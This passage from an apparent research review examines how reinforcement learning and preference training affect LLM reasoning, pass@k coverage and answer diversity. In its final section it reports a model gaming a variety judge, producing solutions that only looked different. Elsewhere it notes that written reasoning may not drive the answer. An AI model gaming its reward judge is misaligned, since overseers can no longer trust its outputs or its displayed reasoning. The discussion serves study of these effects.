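In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a response as correct only if its answer and reasoning were both correct. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition set, and there was none on Minerva.

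Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. On the AIME, after they removed problems with guessable answers, the base model had valid solutions to five of six problems and the trained model to four. Base models also caught up with trained ones on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

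The two studies used different models and may also have judged reasoning by different standards. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. A base model that skips steps fails this test even if its method is sound, so part of the gap may come from the trained model writing out more of its steps.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. The average reward is

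0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Responses with correct reasoning score 0.64 above this average and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training favours correct reasoning. The effect weakens when flawed reasoning often gives the right answer. In the researchers' own training run, nearly all of the model's answers to the easier training questions were eventually right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

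Another possible reply to Yue and colleagues is that models need longer training. Wen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu's team at Nvidia that reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also some loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier runs had stopped too soon and covered only one kind of task. In the run by Yue and colleagues, more training steps reduced coverage, but all the problems were mathematical. Extra training on a single subject may narrow a model in a way that training on varied tasks does not.

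### Rewarding partial progress

The letter shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found suggest that reinforcement learning might also build new skills by combining old ones, but a first success to reward is hard to find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits, and proposes one remedy, a planned sequence of training problems.

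Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tried rewarding partial progress instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

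The model solved the problem in 3.92% of attempts before training. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. When another model also rewarded reaching any of five intermediate results, with larger rewards for later ones, the rate reached 92.2%. Some of the resulting solutions combined partial steps into valid routes that differed from the researchers' own.

This experiment is better evidence that partial credit makes rare successes common than that it lets a model solve problems it never could before. Clay and colleagues present the result as learning beyond the base model's pass@k, but a success rate of 3.92% gives a pass@128 of about 99%, so the problem was already within reach by the standard of Yue and colleagues. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer until its measured rate was zero, the model learned many of the intermediate steps from the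 same rewards but never the answer. Because they trained and tested the model on one problem, it is also unclear whether it learned a method or just one solution.

### Checking and backtracking in base models

Some of the patterns associated with reasoning models appear before any reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues found that the Qwen base model they studied checked its work and backtracked far more than Llama did, which helps explain why training with the same rewards improved Qwen more.

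Yue and colleagues print a response in which Qwen2.5-7B starts over twice before solving a problem correctly. In the problem, 900 people each own candy hearts and may also own a ring, golf clubs or a spade. Given how many own each item, and that 437 own exactly two kinds of item and 234 exactly three, the model must find how many own all four. Its first equation gives a negative number, so it notes an error and starts again. Its second attempt ends in an impossible equation, and its third reaches the correct answer, 73.

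Yue and colleagues present the response as correct reasoning, but its last calculation contains two mistakes. The model adds the four ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too small, and the model subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel. The final method is valid and the backtracking is real, but the example still supports the worry about lucky answers. It also shows how easily a human reader can miss errors in a solution.

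The researchers chose this response from 2,048 attempts, so it shows that the habit exists but not how common it is. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a different Qwen base model used the word "Wait" about 0.3 times per response before reinforcement learning and 5.7 times after.

### Random and wrong rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. According to Clay and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math also began to reason in code more often, and the gains did not carry over consistently to other model families such as OLMo 2. If random rewards raise a model's score, a similar rise after rewarding correct answers doesn't show that the model learned from which answers were correct.

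Clay and colleagues tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards between 0 and 1. When they used 100 mathematics questions, its scores rose, as Shao's team had found. When they used 10,000 general chat prompts, its score on the MATH collection barely improved, and its score on the AMC competition problems fell.

A supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 got worse in both conditions. After training on 100 mathematics questions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. After training on 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of questions strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which helps only if those tendencies are already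 good.

They attribute this to common responses receiving more rewards by chance. That can't be the full explanation, because common responses also receive more below-average rewards by chance. If the reward has the same average r̄ for every response y, the expected update is

r̄ · Σ q(y) ∇ ln q(y) = r̄ · ∇ Σ q(y) = 0

since the probabilities q(y) always add up to 1. The drift must therefore come from chance or from details of the algorithm, such as the limits it places on each update. The two sets of questions also differed in size, subject and how often the model saw each question, so the experiment doesn't isolate breadth. It does show that the gains from random rewards are no general property of reinforcement learning.

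### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues looked within the responses to find where the gain from real rewards arises. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from a set of mathematics problems, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the set with GRPO. On all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They then had the two models write responses together. At every position, both models named their most probable next token. Where the two agreed, the base model sampled a token as usual. Where they differed, the response took the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 to 18.44%, so it recovered

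(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the four per cent that were borrowed came to roughly 250 tokens per response. Each borrowed token also changed the text that the base model continued from. The base model's own responses averaged 3,248 tokens, about half the length.

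The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and "Alright" was the first borrowed token in every response. The researchers separated the effect of "Alright" from that of the later tokens.

| How the response was written | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
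| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 40.00% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |

The opening alone recovered 35% of the gain, and the later tokens recovered another 56% (5.2 percentage points). Using the base model's most likely token at the same positions helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from which token the trained model selected.

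In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had never solved in 16 attempts, about 75% of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words, and only 2.6% were visible signs of reflection, such as "Wait". Forcing "Wait" wherever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens lowered accuracy to 6.25%, and every response with six or more insertions was wrong. The trained model uses the word about as often, but where it fits. In one of the paper's examples, a problem that Clay and colleagues also use, the base model misses that (0, 0) belongs to both sets of solutions, while the mixed response includes a check for overlap.

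### Why hard problems give a different picture

Zhang and colleagues tested the other explanation, sharpening, by raising the base model's probability for each whole response to the fourth power. No program can calculate this for every possible response, so they used a published sampler that repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and decides whether to keep each change.

On MATH-500, sharpening raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. On the AIME, sharpening brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in repetition. The 8,192-token limit may have made this worse.

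Sharpening can only help when the base model already favours good solutions. It often does on MATH-500, where sharpening mostly made the model more reliable on problems that ordinary sampling also solved. Correct solutions to AIME problems are usually a minority of the base model's samples, so sharpening makes them rarer. Shen and colleagues found the same limit with rare chess moves.

The opening word also did less here than in the earlier experiments on MATH-500, where "Okay" brought Olmo-3-7B slightly above its trained version. Difficulty could matter because the opening only starts the right kind of solution, and a longer solution leaves more later decisions to get wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that after a good opening the base model makes each important decision correctly 90% of the time and the trained model 97%. They would then solve 59% and 86% of problems that need five such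 decisions, and 12% and 54% of problems that need 20.

Problem difficulty may not be the only cause, because the experiments also used different models, and Olmo's training text ties "Okay" to reasoning especially closely. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the opening alone on MATH-500, so nobody has compared the opening's effect on easy and hard problems in this pair of models.

### Keeping the gain without losing coverage

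The two models also showed the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, in which the trained model's lead was gone at k = 256. The mixture of the two models did not show this pattern. These figures come from a separate, larger run on the same 120 problems.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
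| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The mixture solved 81 problems at k = 256. It led the trained model by 6.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was similar, but that interval barely included zero. Drawing 92% of whole responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave 61.45%, so mixing within a response mattered. The comparison is based on the number of attempts, not the amount of computation, and the mixture runs both models for every token.

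The trained model's token choices helped the base model solve some of the extra problems, so the trained model's low pass@k coverage doesn't mean that it learned nothing useful for them. Reinforcement learning may teach good token choices while narrowing the range of responses. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the base model couldn't make these choices itself, and 256 attempts couldn't establish that.

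### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

A model can earn the reward without using the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a response's reasoning short after each token and asking for the answer at once. Their score is

(1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If the answer is as likely before the reasoning as after it, the score is zero. A second measure asked whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

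One study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems. A measure of the reasoning's effect on the answer fell in 19 of them, and 18 ended with a score below 0.1. A second measure fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by over 50 points. In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and intersections that led to its answer. In a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

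On the tasks where both scores ended low, models trained to answer directly did about as well as those trained to reason. This supports the view that the written steps were unnecessary. The first score is harder to interpret alone, because it also falls when a model settles on an answer early in its reasoning. If the answer's probability jumps from 10% to 90% a quarter of the way through, the score is only about 0.09 with natural logarithms, even though the first quarter of the reasoning was essential.

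A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures without reducing accuracy, and so did adding the measures to the reward. The result suggests that a correct answer is limited evidence about the text before it. This may not apply to long competition problems, because the models were small and many of the puzzles could be solved without written steps.

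### Retrieval or reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the text of a chain of thought describes reasoning. In Quanta Magazine in July 2026, he offered the working hypothesis that a model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Under this hypothesis, the intermediate text makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and its literal meaning may hardly matter. Mathematics and code improve fastest, on this view, because programs can check the results and so provide clear rewards for combining familiar steps.

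Some experiments fit this hypothesis. Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text on a formal task and saw no loss of performance, and researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Other experiments fit it less well. Placeholder text didn't help Gandhi's Llama model, and solutions full of false claims made Chandra's models worse. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of particular words at particular points accounted for over half of the gain. Kambhampati could reply that some words are better cues, but the hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted which ones.

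Sébastien Bubeck takes nearly the opposite position, telling the magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. He cited the unit distance problem, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had solved. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Bubeck said the published chain of thought lets anyone see how the model reasoned, but OpenAI released a rewritten summary, prepared by two experts with the help of another model. Readers can use the summary to check whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the original chain of thought produced it.

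Kambhampati doesn't dispute the proof, and Bubeck thinks it is more productive to ask what models can do than how they do it. They disagree about explanation, but both sides accept that failures in small open models may not occur in the newest systems.

### Proofs of open problems

The models compared in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest systems of 2026 have done things far beyond the abilities of any of them. Quanta Magazine described the unit distance result as innovative and noted that it drew on ideas from a distant field. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader form of a problem from 1859, with 17.4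 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

One of the October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, bears directly on whether models can go beyond the arguments in their training text. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. A version of the proof passed verification in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and builds it recursively. A code is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, so that a quick test can detect errors. Moshkovitz said this one was neither the long code nor the short code, both from earlier work.

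The model can't have retrieved this proof whole, because nobody had written one. The proof also doesn't look like a familiar method applied to new numbers, unlike the slope calculations in Ruis and colleagues' study. So the strong claim that models can only produce arguments already in their training data is false.

It is still possible that the new construction combines definitions, lemmas and proof techniques that were all in the training text, much as the letter shortcuts combined known rules. Moshkovitz noted that the paper cites a great deal of earlier work, often without explaining why it applies. Human mathematicians also build on published results, and some were still working in this field just before the AI proof came out. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing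 rumours of the AI proof. The novelty of the finished argument doesn't show how far each step was from something the model had read.

The proof also can't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. That would require testing the model's base version on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the new code possible or whether the base model could already produce it, but so rarely that finding it took a long search. Proof checking makes such searches practical. If each independent attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would include at least one correct proof 63% of the time, and a checker could identify it. A published list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

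For the same reason, a famous proof by a model is weak evidence of which reasoning patterns the model uses easily. A model may find a new construction once, with great effort, and still favour common methods and probable answers in everyday use.

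## Preference training and the range of answers models give

A program can check a sum or a formal proof, but not whether a joke is funny or advice is kind. For tasks like joke writing and advice, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train the model to write more like the preferred ones. This preference training makes models more useful as assistants, but it can also narrow the range of their answers, even when many answers would be equally good.

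### How a taste for familiar text narrows answers

Most methods assume that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that people prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers are compared, each has a 50% chance of being preferred if their rewards are equal, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to many such comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train the language model to give answers with higher predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum but trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

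Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the comparisons themselves are biased. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. If raters share this tendency, their choices reflect familiarity as well as quality. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability b(y) as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

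r(y) = u(y) + α · ln b(y)

where u(y) is the true quality of the response and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Inserting this reward into the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β gives

q(y) ∝ b(y) · exp(u(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · ln b(y)) = b(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

Among equally good responses, the quality factor cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to a power above 1. This is the same sharpening that did not explain the gains from reinforcement learning on hard mathematics.

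Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. A reward for quality alone would leave these shares unchanged. If training instead raises them to the power of 2, they become proportional to 0.36 and 0.16, so the first answer gets 0.36/0.52, or 69%.

| α/β | Power | Share of the more familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 11 | 99% |

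A preference for familiar text doesn't always favour the most common idea or method, however, because the formula applies to whole texts and one idea can be worded in many ways. Suppose the 60% is spread evenly over 600 ways of writing one idea, and the 40% over 100 ways of writing another. Each text about the second idea is then four times as probable as each text about the first, and squaring the probabilities raises the second idea's share from 40% to 73%.

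### Measuring the effect in people's ratings

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and calculated each response's average log probability per token under two large base models. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the log probability gap multiplied the odds that raters favoured the more probable response by 1.42 to 1.47.

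The researchers also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Across five base models, the preferred response was more probable about 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match most of these pairs for correctness, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 chose the preferred responses instead of people.

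Even in HelpSteer, matching responses for correctness does not rule out other explanations. If clear, well-organised writing is both more helpful and more probable, raters could be rewarding clarity rather than familiarity.

The estimates also don't show how strongly preference training sharpens a model's answers, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, while the measurement used the average log probability per token. The two are the same for one-token answers, where α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give a power of 6.7, enough to raise an answer's share from 60% to 94%. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the same estimate corresponds to an α of 0.57/200 and a power of only 1.03, which would hardly change their shares.

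Comparing models from successive training stages shows the effect of the loss more directly. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems. They scored variety as 1 minus the average similarity between responses, expressed as a percentage.

| Stage | Variety of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
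| After preference training with DPO | 10.8% |

Each stage cut the variety of Tulu 3's answers by about half, so preference data can't be the only cause. Cross-entropy doesn't make the earlier drop, during supervised fine-tuning, inevitable, because it is lowest when the model matches the proportions in the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with more or less variety than the target, depending on the model and dataset. The earlier drop may therefore come from the particular examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3.

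### Similar answers within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of open-ended answers. From real chatbot conversations, they collected about 26,000 questions that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for stories, slogans or ideas. They selected 100 for testing, sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, and analysed 25 of the models in detail.

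The researchers compared responses using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity between the model's responses was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case contained several identical phrases.

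Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group used weaving. The researchers don't establish why the models agree so much, but overlapping training data, text written by other models and similar preference training could all contribute.

Their human ratings suggest another way preference training could narrow answers. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human ratings among responses that people considered about equally good than they did overall. A reward model that ranks equally good answers too confidently would push a model towards one of them, even if raters didn't prefer familiar answers. Some of this weaker agreement is a statistical effect, though, because correlations tend to shrink when the ratings differ little.

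Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Responses to unrelated questions score about 0.11, but that baseline is too low because any two sensible answers to the same question share its topic and vocabulary. Using responses from Jiang and colleagues' original study, they measured pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of one model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess similarity is therefore real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions implies.

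Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids embeddings. In 2,150 responses from the original study, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. This contradicts the description of two main clusters but is strong evidence of agreement on one idea. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested with newer models.

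Measuring how much of this agreement is specific to models requires human answers to the same questions, because people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on standardised creativity tests. It found models' answers substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in answer structure.

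### Different wording or different methods

A model can vary its wording while always reasoning in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, illustrate what a different method means with a counting problem. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers of 8, leaving one cube out. One method splits the problem by the colour of the missing cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260 towers. Another notices that adding the leftover cube on top turns every tower of 8 into exactly one tower of 9, so the answer is

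9! / (2! · 3! · 4!) = 1,260

The two solutions share the question, much of the notation and the answer, but depend on different insights.

Embeddings often miss differences in approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two people judged each of 80 pairs, and they agreed on 80%. Standard measures based on shared words or embeddings often did not match the human labels. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing the approach, the measures scored the reworded pairs as further apart than pairs that used different approaches.

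Low scores on these measures can't show that preference training reduces the variety of reasoning. The poems from Tulu 3 show that responses became more alike in wording or content. No one has compared the number of solution methods before and after preference training in the same way. Lee and colleagues found fewer approaches after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, but those rewards don't depend on what raters like.

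Yang and colleagues counted the methods four finished models used to solve 80 competition problems. Solutions that people posted on a mathematics forum contained 217 distinct methods. When asked for several methods per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 184 valid ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. The gaps were largest in geometry. Together, the models found 175 of the human methods and 50 that were not in the forum's solutions.

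This comparison favours humans, because each model answered once while the forum pooled solutions from many people. The researchers ran the models two more times on 20 of the problems. The best model then covered 39 of 55 human methods, so extra attempts did not close the gap. The totals also depend on what counts as a separate method. For the cube problem, the coders grouped subtracting impossible colourings and splitting by missing colour as one method.

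In public debate, the similarity extends to the reasons models give. *Argument Collapse* (2026) finds that models asked a contested question repeatedly make the same main argument, often one that at least one human writer also made. The similarity is in content rather than wording, but the study does not trace it to preference training. Few studies have tested planning for this kind of similarity, and Lee and colleagues suggest that planning may need its own definition of what counts as a different approach.

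### Asking for several answers

If preference training mainly changes which answer a model gives first, a different request might elicit the other answers. Zhang and colleagues propose a technique called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several responses and the probability of each. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke five times.

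The researchers argue that even if a model has one dominant answer to each prompt, its dominant answer to this prompt can be a list that reflects the variety of the base model. Their proof shows that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, but it does not show that training makes them accurate. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states came close to the states' frequencies in a public collection of training text.

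People rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. On the Tulu 3 model after DPO, verbalized sampling raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, which is two thirds of the base model's level. The trained model could therefore still produce much of that variety, but it rarely did so in response to an ordinary request.

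The basic technique somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, as judged by another language model, though less in larger models. Asking the larger models to reason before listing their answers even improved quality. On factual questions with many right answers, nearly all responses remained correct. Writing several candidates wastes time and computation if the user needs only one.

Asking for probabilities may not be essential to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers with the simple request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. But the two prompts also put the instruction in different places. When the instruction was in the same place, adding probabilities changed coverage by −6 to +6 percentage points,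 depending on the model and the position.

Rewording the request can also increase measured variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternative prompts on 15 models, including one that told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. All five raised most embedding-based measures of variety. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The evidence that the prompts produced more ideas is weak, because the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance, and many more responses became impossible to classify. The researchers did not measure quality.

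### Thinking in another language

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) changed the language of the model's reasoning instead of changing the request. They opened the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into another language, which led the model to continue in that language. They then had it give its final answer in English.

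The researchers sampled 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and used a classifier to count those that differed in more than wording. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English, 6.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language each time. Across four models, reasoning in a language other than English lowered quality by an average of 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100, as graded by GPT-4o mini.

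Languages whose internal representations lay further from those of English tended to produce more variety. Xu and Zhang attribute this to different regions of the model's "thinking space". A simpler possibility is that models reason less consistently in languages they know less well. The experiment counted distinct final answers to questions that have more than one acceptable answer, so it doesn't show whether a model would solve a mathematics problem by a different method in Hebrew.

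### Getting different methods

Explicitly asking a model for different methods can lower its accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 95% of the problems when asked for one solution and 86% when asked for several, even though one correct solution was enough for a problem to count as solved. The other three models' accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues tried to build the variety into reinforcement learning on mathematics by rewarding correct solutions that a language model judged to use a less common approach, but variety fell. Before training, 16 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B contained 2.3 different approaches on average, according to a separate judge that the researchers had checked against human labels. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.8, and adding the reward for variety reduced it to between 1.4 and 1.5. The model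 had learned to write solutions that only appeared different to the judge used in training.

Varied methods are still worth pursuing, because trying several approaches is more likely to succeed than trying several versions of one. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of approaches among a fixed number of candidate solutions, three models solved more problems. A related experiment suggests that this benefit is limited, since training a model to look for alternative approaches helped mainly on problems where it could already carry out those approaches.
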